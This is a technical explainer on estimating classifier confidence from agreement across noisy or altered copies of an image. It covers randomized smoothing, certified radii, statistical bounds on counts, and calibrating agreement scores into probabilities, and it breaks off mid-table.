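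Many classifiers also rescale the pixel values before the first layer. For ImageNet, a common choice is to subtract the average of each colour channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation, which is about 0.225. Noise of 0.25 added after this step corresponds to 0.056 on the scale from 0 to 1. Noise levels from different studies can be compared only if the studies report both the image size and the stage at which the noise is added.

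At a noise level of 0.25, clipping makes a black pixel brighter by 0.10 on average and reduces the standard deviation of its noise to 0.15. White pixels become darker by the same amount, so clipping lowers the picture's contrast as well as weakening the noise. Leaving the values unclipped avoids this, but gives the network inputs that no ordinary image file could contain.

The direct way to choose σ is to test several values on labeled images that the classifier did not train on. The best value may depend on the measure, since the σ with the best AUROC or AURC may not have the lowest ECE. The final evaluation needs a separate set of images, because the chosen σ looks slightly better on the images used to choose it than on new ones.

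This tuning requires labels, even though calculating agreement does not. Tao and colleagues present their method as needing no extra data or label information, but they chose the noise with 5,000 labeled images for each CIFAR dataset and a fifth of the ImageNet validation set. For users without such images, they recommend altering the picture in the same ways as during training, since the network can still recognize the altered picture.

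### Noise aimed at part of the image

Gaussian noise changes every pixel, including many that hardly affect the label. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) concentrates the changes on the pixels that matter most. The method uses attributions, which divide the score of the predicted class among the pixels. Integrated gradients, a common technique for computing attributions, starts from a baseline such as an all-black picture and adds up each pixel's effect on the score as the baseline gradually turns into the real image.

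With a black baseline, the method divides each pixel's attribution $A_j$ by its value $x_j$ to estimate how sensitive the score is to that pixel. It then gives the pixel a probability of being changed:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 and attributions of 2.0, 0.8 and −0.1. The ratios of attribution to value are 4, 1 and −0.5. Their absolute values, scaled to sum to 1, give the probabilities 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. The method makes many copies of the image, replacing pixels with their baseline values according to these probabilities. The confidence is the fraction of copies that keep the original label, as in the ordinary agreement score.

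Jha and colleagues argue that this needs far fewer copies than a broad search around the image, because a few pixels often have most of the influence. The noise level is now the number of pixels replaced. As written, their algorithm replaces only one value per copy on average, because the probabilities add up to 1, and that would rarely change the label of a large photograph. In their illustration they hide more, up to the top 4% of attributions. A photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, keeps its label. When the photograph also contains a sticker designed to make the network label it "banana", many of the copies are labelled "yawl" again. *Attribution Based Confidence ABC for Deep Learning Models*, a poster on the method, reports that hiding 0.4% of attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with such stickers.

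A sticker is a favourable case because the wrong label depends on one small area, whereas the pixels behind an ordinary error may be spread across the picture. NeurIPS accepted *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), but in the published reviews, one reviewer doubted that attributions on ImageNet photographs are concentrated enough for the method to help much. Another objected that an all-black baseline can't assign any importance to black pixels. That reviewer also asked for the AUROC for finding misclassified images, and remained unconvinced that the method was better than Platt scaling, a standard way of fitting confidence to labelled data.

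The baseline can cause another problem. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) question whether the method would work for an unfamiliar image that gets the same label as the baseline. Replacing pixels would move such an image towards the baseline, which has the same label, so a wrong prediction could keep a high score.

A sliding noise mask, which needs no attributions, covers a small square of the image with random colours. The square moves across the picture, and the network classifies the image at each position. A 3 × 3 square that moves one pixel at a time over a CIFAR-10 image produces 900 copies. The method can reveal a label that depends on one small detail, but it won't detect an error that the whole picture supports. Random cropping during training may also make a network less sensitive to a missing patch. So far, the method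 has not consistently improved on softmax confidence for ordinary test images.

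## How many noisy copies are needed, and what can they guarantee?

An agreement score from a limited number of copies estimates the expected agreement score, the share that would agree if the number of copies were unlimited. About a hundred copies usually bring the estimate within a few percentage points. Proving that no small change to the image can alter the smoothed classifier's label takes far more copies, often 100,000. Agreement measures how stable the label is, so no number of copies can establish that the label is right.

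### The error of a count

Every copy gets fresh noise and either keeps the clean prediction or loses it. For a fixed image and classifier, the number of copies that keep it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The copies are independent draws of noise, though not independent evidence about the true label, because the same classifier labels them all. If the expected score is $A$, the typical error of the estimate is the standard error:

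$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

| Copies | Standard error when the expected score is 0.9 | Highest flip probability still plausible after no flips (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.03% |

Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many copies. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so a large photograph needs no more copies than a thumbnail for the same precision, although each run takes more computation.

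The last column applies when every copy keeps the label. If the flip probability were 3%, a hundred copies would all keep the label about 5% of the time, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048. A score of 1 from a hundred copies is therefore compatible with a flip probability of almost 3%. The standard error formula is misleading here because it gives an error of zero when the observed score of 1 is substituted for $A$.

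Using few copies also makes the ranking of images less reliable. Suppose one image has an expected score of 0.99 and another has 0.95. With 20 copies each, the first image scores higher 57% of the time, the two tie 36% of the time, and the second scores higher 7% of the time. If the first prediction is correct and the second is wrong, this pair contributes about 0.75 to the AUROC instead of 1. With 100 copies the order is right 94% of the time, and with 1,000 it is almost always right. Most predictions of an accurate classifier under weak noise have expected scores close to 1, so ranking them depends on differences this small. For images with expected scores of 0.9 and 0.5, 20 copies are usually enough to get the order right.

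### Exact bounds on the expected score

Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that gives valid bounds at any sample size, including when every copy agrees. Its lower bound is the expected score at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of agreeing copies equals a small chosen value.

In the earlier example, 17 of 20 copies kept the label "cat". If the expected score were 0.656, the chance of 17 or more copies keeping the label would be 5%, and for any lower expected score it would be smaller. We can therefore state with 95% confidence that the expected score is at least 0.656. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.97. If 850 of 1,000 copies had kept the label, the score would still be 0.85, but the interval would narrow to between 0.83 and 0.87.

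When all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound has a simple form. With α for the accepted error rate, it is the value whose $n$-th power equals α:

$$\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n}$$

For 100 copies and α = 0.05 this gives 0.970, which is the 3% flip probability in the table.

The "95%" describes how reliable the method is over repeated draws of noise, not the probability that the prediction is correct. Displaying it beside a label would encourage users to confuse the two.

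### Choosing a label and measuring it on the same copies

Unlike the majority share, the observed agreement score is correct on average, because its reference label comes from the clean image and doesn't depend on the noise. The majority share uses the same noisy copies to find the most frequent label and to measure how frequent it is. This favors labels that happened to appear often in those copies, so the estimate is too high on average.

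Suppose a classifier labels noisy copies of an image "cat" or "fox" with a probability of 0.5 each. In 20 copies, one label will usually be ahead by chance. The majority share averages 0.59 with 20 copies and 0.54 with 100. More labels make this overestimate worse, because any of them could get a high count by chance.

The remedy is to pick the label from a small batch of noisy copies, then measure that label's share in a fresh batch. If the first batch yields the wrong label, its share in the second will probably be low, so the mistake wastes some computation but doesn't produce a false claim.

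### Predicting with the option to abstain

Cohen and colleagues apply these ideas to the smoothed classifier, which returns the label most probable under the noise. Nobody can compute that label exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by counting, and the procedure abstains when the count is too close:

1. Label $n$ noisy copies of the image.
2. Find the two most frequent labels and their counts, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
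3. Calculate how often a fair coin, tossed $n_A + n_B$ times, would give a split at least this uneven in either direction.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the most frequent label. Otherwise abstain.

The test is two-sided because no one chose the leading label in advance. With this test, the probability of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's is at most α.

If 20 noisy copies split into 17 "cat" and 3 "fox", a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 0.26% of the time, so the procedure returns "cat" at α = 0.05 but abstains at α = 0.001, the value Cohen and colleagues used. With 18 against 2, it would return "cat" at either setting.

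They tested the procedure on ImageNet at a noise level of 0.25. The table gives the share of test images with each outcome.

| Copies | Right label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 copies cut abstentions by 11 percentage points. Of these, 4 points became right answers and 7 became wrong ones. Accuracy on answered images fell from 74% to 70%, and each prediction took 15 seconds instead of 0.15.

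Fewer copies gave better accuracy here because abstention roughly filtered out images with a low majority share. When two labels account for all the copies, the more common label needs 67% of 100 copies to pass the test, but only about 52% of 10,000. The larger sample identified the smoothed classifier's label more reliably, including on images where that label was wrong. The accuracy difference is some evidence that errors are more common when the majority share is low. But an engineer who wants to filter on the share should set a threshold directly, because the test's threshold falls as the number of copies rises.

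Almost none of the wrong answers came from sampling error. In each row, the share of images whose label differed from the smoothed classifier's rounded to zero. Cohen and colleagues couldn't compute the smoothed classifier's label exactly, so they approximated it with the most frequent label over 100,000 copies. So nearly all of the 30% in the bottom row are mistakes the smoothed classifier itself makes. Not all of these errors are strongly stable, since a label can pass with little more than half the copies.

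### From a share to a certified radius

A high share under random noise also limits how much a deliberate change can affect the smoothed classifier. Suppose someone adds a fixed change of length $r$ to the image. The noisy copies now cluster around the altered image, but if $r$ is small compared with the noise level, the new cluster overlaps heavily with the old one. Most of the pixel patterns that were classified as "cat" before are still likely to occur, so the share of "cat" can't fall far.

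To find out how far, Cohen and colleagues considered every possible classifier that gives "cat" a share of at least $p$ around the original image. They used a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to identify the one whose "cat" share drops most when the image moves. It is a linear classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the change. After the change, its share of "cat" is

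$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. The share stays above one half, and "cat" stays the most probable label, as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. No change shorter than this can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

For a two-class linear classifier, whose expected agreement score is Φ(m/σ), the certified radius is exactly the distance $m$ to the boundary. For other classifiers, the radius is guaranteed to be safe, but the full safe distance may be much longer. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed label is the same for every input, yet whose certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero. They also proved that no larger radius can be certified without more information about the classifier.

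The certification procedure uses two batches of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies in the first and 100,000 in the second, with α = 0.001:

1. Label the first batch and pick the most frequent label.
2. Label the second, fresh batch and count how many copies receive that label.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its share.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

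Suppose 98% of the second batch agree at a noise level of 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound is 0.9786 and the certified radius is 0.51. With only 100 copies, the lower bound drops to 0.893 and the radius to 0.31. The image and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the radius is smaller only because fewer copies give a less certain estimate of the agreement rate.

Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

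The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't protect a system that outputs the clean prediction and shows the agreement score beside it. In the earlier example of a thin "fox" spike close to a "cat" image, the smoothed classifier could have a large certified radius, while a change of 0.1 to the image would still alter the clean prediction.

Near the edge of the radius, the formula guarantees only that slightly more than half the copies will be classified as "cat", so the prediction procedure, which uses a limited sample, will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this to force abstentions, even without being able to change the label.

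### The ceiling when every copy agrees

Even if all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the true share could be below 1, so the number of copies limits the radius. With α = 0.001, the lower bound on the share is then $0.001^{1/n}$, and substituting this bound into the formula above gives the largest possible radius.

| Copies | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
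|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.708 | 0.55σ | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ | 1.09 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to a million adds only about half of σ to the maximum radius. Stronger noise increases the maximum radius proportionally, but it usually lowers accuracy and makes unanimous counts rarer.

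On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report that 61% of images were both correctly labeled and certified to a radius of 0.25, 42% to 0.5 and 25% to 0.75. The share fell to zero at a radius of 1.0 because of the ceiling, since 100,000 copies can't certify any radius beyond 0.95 at that noise level. Many images may have been stable at 1.0, but there were too few copies to prove it.

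### A guarantee of stability

The certification procedure doesn't use the true label. With 100,000 copies, the classifier that answers "cat" to every picture would get the maximum radius of 3.8σ on every image, including the 70 out of 100 it misclassifies. The certificates are valid because no change to those images would change the classifier's answer.

This distinction is easy to miss in published results because researchers usually report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if its label is both certified and correct. Calculating it requires the true labels, which researchers have for their test images. A user with a new image gets only the predicted label and the radius, and has to judge from other evidence whether the label is right.

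The error rate α limits the probability that random noise causes the procedure to issue an invalid radius for an image. At α = 0.001, this probability is at most 0.1% per image, which allows an average of up to ten invalid certificates over 10,000 images. The error rate is unrelated to the number of wrong labels.

### Replacing copies with a formula

Han and colleagues report that plain counting needed about 10,000 copies per image to converge for small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. That figure reflects the precision they wanted. The standard error is at most 0.005 with 10,000 copies and at most 0.05 with 100. The larger error may be acceptable to an engineer who only wants to send doubtful images to a person.

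The Taylor estimator needs no noisy copies because it treats the network as linear near the image. It runs the network on the clean image and computes how steeply the score gap between the predicted class and each rival changes with the pixels. Dividing each gap by its steepness estimates the distance to that rival's boundary. The multivariate normal formula for linear classifiers then converts these distances into an expected agreement score.

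The approximation can fail away from the clean image, where most noisy copies lie. Han and colleagues therefore propose the minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator, which averages the gaps and their steepness over a few noisy copies. They found that it converged with about five copies. It was more accurate than the earlier version in their tests, though these used 500 copies.

For 50 CIFAR-10 images at a noise level of 0.1, plain counting with 10,000 copies took almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor. The Taylor estimator took 2 seconds, and the MMSE estimator with five copies took 6 seconds.

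Both estimators need the network's gradients, the rates at which its outputs change with each pixel. A user who receives only labels from a commercial service can't compute these gradients. The estimators also give no confidence bound. Averaging over more copies doesn't remove the error from curved boundaries, whereas plain counting approaches the right answer for a boundary of any shape. The estimators are therefore useful for scoring large numbers of images under weak noise, but not for issuing certificates.

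Han and colleagues also tried softmax confidence as an estimate of agreement that requires no extra computation. In theory the two can match for a linear classifier whose class boundaries are at right angles and whose logit gaps are equally steep. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and softmax confidence was the least accurate estimator in their tests. It doesn't change with the noise level, while agreement does, so it can be close at one noise level and far off at another.

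### Stopping early

Many images need few copies because the answer is soon clear. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) therefore certifies images in stages. The user sets a target radius. The procedure picks a label, classifies 100 fresh noisy copies, and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the share of copies given that label. If the lower bound is high enough for the target radius, it issues the certificate. If even the upper bound is too low, it stops without certifying the image. Otherwise it continues with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, and finally 120,000.

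Each stage adds another chance that random noise will produce a false pass. With four stages and an error rate of 0.001 at each, the total risk could approach 0.004. Horváth and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error rate by the number of stages, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. This makes each bound slightly weaker, which is why the last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000.

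In a test of the procedure on a CIFAR-10 network, with the noise level and target radius both set to 0.25, the first 100 copies were enough to settle 75% of the images, and only 3% needed the final stage. The average image required about 4,900 copies, a twentieth of the standard number. The largest saving, a factor of 55, was for a group of ten networks at the same radius.

At a target radius of 0.75, the saving for the single network fell to a factor of about 6. That radius is three times the noise level, and even 1,000 unanimous copies aren't enough to certify it. The first two stages can therefore only reject images, and certifying any image takes at least 10,000 copies.

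The same idea works for an agreement score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a system accepts a prediction only if its expected score is above 0.9. If the first 29 copies all keep the label, the system can accept the prediction with 95% confidence. A threshold of 0.99 would require 299 unanimous copies. If half of the first 20 copies lose the label, the score is clearly below either threshold, so the system can reject the prediction without running more. A designer who checks the count repeatedly needs a correction like the one above, because otherwise an image just below the threshold gets many chances to pass.

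Early stopping can determine whether an image's score is above a chosen value, but its score estimates are rough for images that stop early. A system that ranks all its predictions needs comparably precise scores for the images it has to separate, so it should use more copies for images with similar scores.

Choosing a different noise level for each image can complicate a certificate without reducing the computation it needs. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to set the level. The ordinary certificate assumes a fixed noise level, but a small change to the image could change the level this network outputs. They therefore bounded the range of levels it might output for nearby images, calculated a radius for levels across that range, and kept the smallest. If any of those levels led to a wrong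 label or an abstention, they counted the radius as zero.

### Certifying confidence as well as the label

Counting labels ignores how strongly the network favoured each one. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, instead average the softmax values over the noisy copies and calculate how much a small change to the image could lower the average.

The simplest bound uses only the average value across the noisy copies. Suppose every copy gives "cat" a value of 0.55. The average would be the same for a classifier that gives "cat" a value of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so the bound has to cover that case too. That classifier's average could fall below 0.5 after a change to the image of size 0.13σ.

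Kumar and colleagues get a better bound from the full distribution of values. They choose a series of cut-offs $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_k$ and calculate a lower bound $p_j$ on the share of copies with a value of at least $s_j$. A change of length $r$ can reduce each share only as far as the earlier formula allows. Adding up the steps gives the lowest possible average after the change:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad s_0 = 0$$

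In the example, all the copies have the value 0.55, so if we knew the shares exactly, the average could not fall. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, we know them to within about 0.006. At a noise level of 0.25, the formula then guarantees an average above 0.5 for any change shorter than 0.29, while the simple bound guarantees it only for changes shorter than 0.03. This is an extreme case, but the fuller method also gave clearly better results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

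To motivate their work, Kumar and colleagues compared certified radii with softmax scores for two of the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, at a noise level of 0.25, and found very little correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores but small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores but large radii. Many of the ImageNet images had the maximum radius of 0.95, which must weaken the correlation, since images with very different stability can share that value. The result still suggests that stability under noise and softmax confidence measure different things. The comparison didn't test which better identifies wrong labels.

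The word "confidence" in the paper's title refers to the network's own output. The certificate guarantees that a small change can't push the average score below a stated value. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee calibration.

### The limit of more copies

Horváth and colleagues compared using more noisy copies with using an ensemble, which averages the logits of several networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Noise affects the networks somewhat differently, so the average varies less than the logits of any one network. In an example based on one CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 copies, replacing one network with an ensemble of 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Running 50 times as many copies through the single network raised it by only 28%, because extra copies could only bring the lower bound closer to the network's true share, while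 the ensemble raised the share itself.

A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more correct labels either. For CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist deliberate changes, a group of ten had an average certified radius of 0.730, compared with 0.707 for a single network. On 500 test images, accuracy was 52.4% for the group and 52.6% for the single network.

The same limit applies to a plain agreement score. Suppose predictions with an expected score of 0.98 are right only 80% of the time. Increasing the number of copies from 20 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of each score from 0.03 to 0.0014, but the scores still overstate accuracy by 18 percentage points.

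## How is agreement turned into a probability of being right?

Engineers turn an agreement score into a probability by measuring how often predictions with that score are right on images with known labels. The score depends on the noise level, so a score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance of being right. In the linear example, an image at distance 0.5 from the boundary has an expected score of 0.98 at a noise level of 0.25 and 0.69 at a noise level of 1. The clean prediction is the same in both cases, so it is equally likely to be right.

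Agreement measures how often the classifier repeats its clean prediction on altered copies, which can differ from how often it is right. Bahat and Shakhnarovich treated the copies as substitutes for other photographs of the same scene, and wanted to know how accurate the classifier was on that scene. If it labeled 9 of 10 such photographs correctly, 90% would be a sensible confidence. But the correct label of a new image is unknown, so the score counts matches with the clean prediction instead. If that prediction is wrong, every copy that matches it is also wrong but still raises the score.

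### Fitting the conversion on labeled images

The simplest conversion is a lookup table. Suppose an engineer makes ten noisy copies of each of 1,000 labeled images and gets these invented results:

| Copies that keep the label | Images | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| 9 of 10 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 8 of 10 | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 7 or fewer | 80 | 36 | 45% |

A new image with a score of 0.9 then gets a probability of 0.75. The labeled images have to come from outside the training set and should resemble the images the classifier will be used on. The noise level and the number of copies must also stay the same, since changing either would change the table.

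The calibration curve plots actual accuracy against stated confidence. Lane describes the ideal correction as one that cancels this curve, so that corrected confidence equals accuracy. A table does this well only if every row has enough images. The 75% in the second row, based on 80 images, has a typical error of about 5 percentage points, and using fifty copies would spread the table's images over up to 51 rows. A formula with one or two adjustable numbers avoids this problem by using all the images at once, but it can be wrong everywhere if its shape is wrong.

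A conversion that always rises with the score keeps the predictions in the same order, so it can improve the ECE and the Brier score but can't change the AUROC.

### Models that return only a label

Converting agreement into a probability of being right matters most when a closed model, which customers can query but not inspect, returns only a label. An engineer who has the softmax confidence can instead correct it directly, for instance by temperature scaling.

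The large models that now answer questions about pictures often return little more than the answer. *Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of closed language models, notes that recent models increasingly hide even the probabilities of the words they produce. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty scores for vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and return text. Google's Gemini models did not provide word probabilities, so for them the comparison could include only scores calculated from the answers.

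Asking the model how confident it is seems to be a poor substitute for measuring agreement. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had three models rate their confidence out of five on 318 cases. Every model's average rating was between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings had almost no relation to how difficult the dermatologists found the cases. When the models gave the top rating, Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 47%.

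### From agreement to softmax confidence

Pitas and Arbel derived a formula that estimates the hidden softmax confidence from the agreement score. They start with two classes and divide the network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features $z$, and a last layer, which turns the features into the logit gap $g = w^\top z + b$. The softmax confidence in the predicted label is then $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so they only need to find $g$.

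1. Weak noise changes the features almost in proportion to the change in the pixels. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of these rates of change.
2. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the pixels therefore adds roughly Gaussian noise to the logit gap, with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert Jw\rVert$.
3. The label survives if the gap stays positive, which happens with probability $A = \Phi\left(g/(\sigma\lVert Jw\rVert)\right)$.
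4. Solving for the gap gives $g = \sigma\lVert Jw\rVert\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$. Putting this into the softmax formula gives

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma\lVert Jw\rVert\,\Phi^{-1}(A)}}$$

A customer who sees only labels can't calculate $\lVert Jw\rVert$, which also differs between images. Pitas and Arbel therefore replace the whole factor with one number, $a$, for all images:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(A)}}$$

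For a score of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ is 1.28, so with $a = 1$ the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.28}) = 0.78$. Other values of $a$ give very different results:

| Agreement score | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.7 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.9998 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.0000 |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.0000 |

With a value of about 1.7, the formula leaves the score almost unchanged. Smaller values pull it towards 0.5, and larger ones turn any clear majority into near certainty.

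The derivation gives only the softmax confidence, which may itself be badly calibrated. Pitas and Arbel use the true labels when they choose $a$ by testing several values on labeled images. Dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ would also divide $a$ by $T$, so choosing $a$ this way also has the effect of temperature scaling.

For more than two classes, the method treats the decision as a choice between the predicted class and the next most likely one, and divides the remaining probability equally among all the other classes. The formula still gives a probability of 0.5 for a score of 0.5, whatever the value of $a$. If predictions with that score are right only 30% of the time, changing $a$ can't correct the error.

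The search for $a$ was also coarse. Pitas and Arbel tried nine values from 0.001 to 100, but none between 1 and 10. Between those two values, the formula goes from lowering most confidences to making nearly all of them certain, as the table shows. A finer search might have improved their results.

### Results against a baseline of complete confidence

Pitas and Arbel tested the formula on standard networks rather than a commercial service, using only the labels the networks output. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they chose the settings on 1,000 labeled test images and evaluated them on the other 9,000. They tried Gaussian noise levels from 0.01 to 0.2, as well as rotations, elastic deformations that warp the picture, and affine changes that combine rotation, shifting and scaling.

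The results below, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50 copies, include their baseline of 100% confidence in every prediction:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% confidence | 0.932 | 0.068 | 0.500 | 0.137 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.925 | 0.044 | 0.698 | 0.132 |
| Affine changes | 0.924 | 0.061 | 0.763 | 0.147 |
| Elastic deformation | 0.909 | 0.042 | 0.903 | 0.151 |
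| Rotation | 0.924 | 0.027 | 0.877 | 0.128 |

Rotation clearly beat Gaussian noise here. Accuracy probably changes because, when almost no copies keep the original label, that label can end up with a lower probability than the other classes, which changes the method's answer. Affine changes and elastic deformation improved the ECE and the AUROC but worsened the Brier score, which in this version is summed over all classes.

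Some models' confidence scores are close to 1 for every answer. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on 2,000 questions about pictures. The model's average confidence, calculated from word probabilities, was 0.999, but its accuracy was 55.6%.

A fairer baseline would use the labeled images that Pitas and Arbel needed anyway to choose $a$. From those images, a designer could learn that the ResNet-18 is right about 93.2% of the time and give every prediction a confidence of 0.932. The ECE would be close to zero and the Brier score about 0.131, slightly better than with Gaussian noise and slightly worse than with rotation. So most of the improvement in calibration is available without any noisy copies. The copies add a ranking of predictions by confidence. Softmax confidence, if available, is a much stronger baseline for ranking, and Kalita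 and Singh found that it detected errors better than agreement did, on average, in clean images.

On ImageNet, with only two copies per image, Gaussian noise had almost no effect. For an EfficientNet, the ECE went from 0.158 to 0.157, the AUROC went from 0.500 to 0.508, and the Brier score stayed at 0.316. Across all four networks, the AUROC was at most 0.529 with Gaussian noise and between 0.585 and 0.659 with rotation. Two copies can give only the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, and the formula leaves all three unchanged for any value of $a$, so the choice of $a$ cannot calibrate them.

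Increasing the number of copies from 10 to 50 consistently improved the Brier score across the datasets, networks and alterations that Pitas and Arbel compared. One likely reason is that the formula gives a probability of 1 when every copy keeps the label. An image with an expected score of 0.9 keeps its label on every copy 35% of the time with 10 copies, but only 0.5% of the time with 50.

### Why Gaussian noise lagged behind rotation

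Pitas and Arbel propose two explanations, both based on how an alteration of the image affects the features.

The same pixel noise can disturb the features of some images much more than those of others. Suppose two images both have a logit gap of 2, which gives a softmax confidence of 0.88. If the noise moves the gap by 1 in one image and by 4 in the other, the expected agreement scores are Φ(2) = 0.98 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69. Recovering 0.88 would take $a = 1$ for the first image and $a = 4$ for the second, but the formula uses a single value for all images. The resulting error in estimating softmax confidence need not make the formula worse at predicting correctness, because a strong reaction to noise might itself be a sign that the network is more likely to be wrong.

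The other explanation is that the noise in the logit gap may not follow a normal distribution. If so, Φ⁻¹ is the wrong function for converting agreement into a gap. Pitas and Arbel found that Gaussian noise on the pixels produces lopsided distributions with a heavier tail on the positive side, especially on CIFAR-10.

They measured both problems, one by the spread of the distributions between images and the other by the largest distance between the average distribution and the best-fitting normal curve. Over all datasets and networks, both measures correlated positively with ECE, at 0.42 and 0.46. The pattern was very strong on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 both correlations were negative and too weak to be conclusive. For a MobileNet on CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise scored lower than rotation on both measures but had a higher ECE (0.053 against 0.035).

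On that MobileNet, the AUROC was 0.603 with Gaussian noise and 0.875 with rotation. A wrongly shaped curve also can't explain this difference, because any rising curve keeps the order of the scores. The more direct explanation is that rotating a picture changed wrong labels more selectively than adding noise did.

### A learned curve

To correct the shape, Pitas and Arbel measured the distribution of the noise in the logit gap on CIFAR-10, where they had full access to the networks. They then used this measured curve in place of the normal one on CIFAR-100, with networks of the same designs and ten noisy copies per image:

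| Network | ECE, normal curve | ECE, learned curve | AUROC, normal curve | AUROC, learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.165 | 0.010 | 0.706 | 0.538 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.205 | 0.071 | 0.715 | 0.637 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.169 | 0.053 | 0.747 | 0.647 |

The ECE fell sharply, but so did the AUROC. The new curve alone can't explain the lower AUROC, because it would have kept the scores in the same order. Pitas and Arbel also chose the noise level again, favouring settings with a low ECE. The search probably settled on weaker noise, since the ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 0.639 to 0.672, close to its 0.684 on clean images. With weaker noise, more images tie at an agreement of 1, which would explain the lower AUROC.

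The MobileNet has an excellent ECE, but its AUROC of 0.538 is barely better than guessing, so its scores hardly separate right predictions from wrong ones. Giving every prediction a confidence equal to the network's clean accuracy would produce Brier scores of about 0.42, 0.53 and 0.48 for the three networks. The learned curve gave nearly the same scores, 0.42, 0.54 and 0.48.

For a system that sends doubtful images to a person, it is therefore safer to choose the noise level by AUROC or AURC than by ECE alone. Fitting the conversion from agreement to probability separately afterwards can correct the calibration without changing the ranking.

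The learned curve still requires labeled images. Pitas and Arbel recommend working out the alteration and the curve on open networks before applying them to the closed one, but they fitted $a$ on labeled images from the new dataset. It is unclear whether a curve measured on an open network suits a closed one whose design is unknown.

### Correcting small counts

With $a = 1$, the probability is 0.78 when nine of ten copies match and exactly 1 when all ten match. Unanimous agreement gives a probability of 1 for every positive value of $a$, because $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. This affects many images, since unanimous agreement is common under weak noise.

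A simple repair is to pretend that there were two more copies, one that kept the label and one that lost it. If $k$ of $n$ copies agree, the corrected share is

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Statisticians know this as Laplace's rule of succession. It is the average value of the expected score, given the count, if every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. With $a = 1$ it has this effect:

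| Copies that keep the label | Probability without correction | Corrected share | Probability with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
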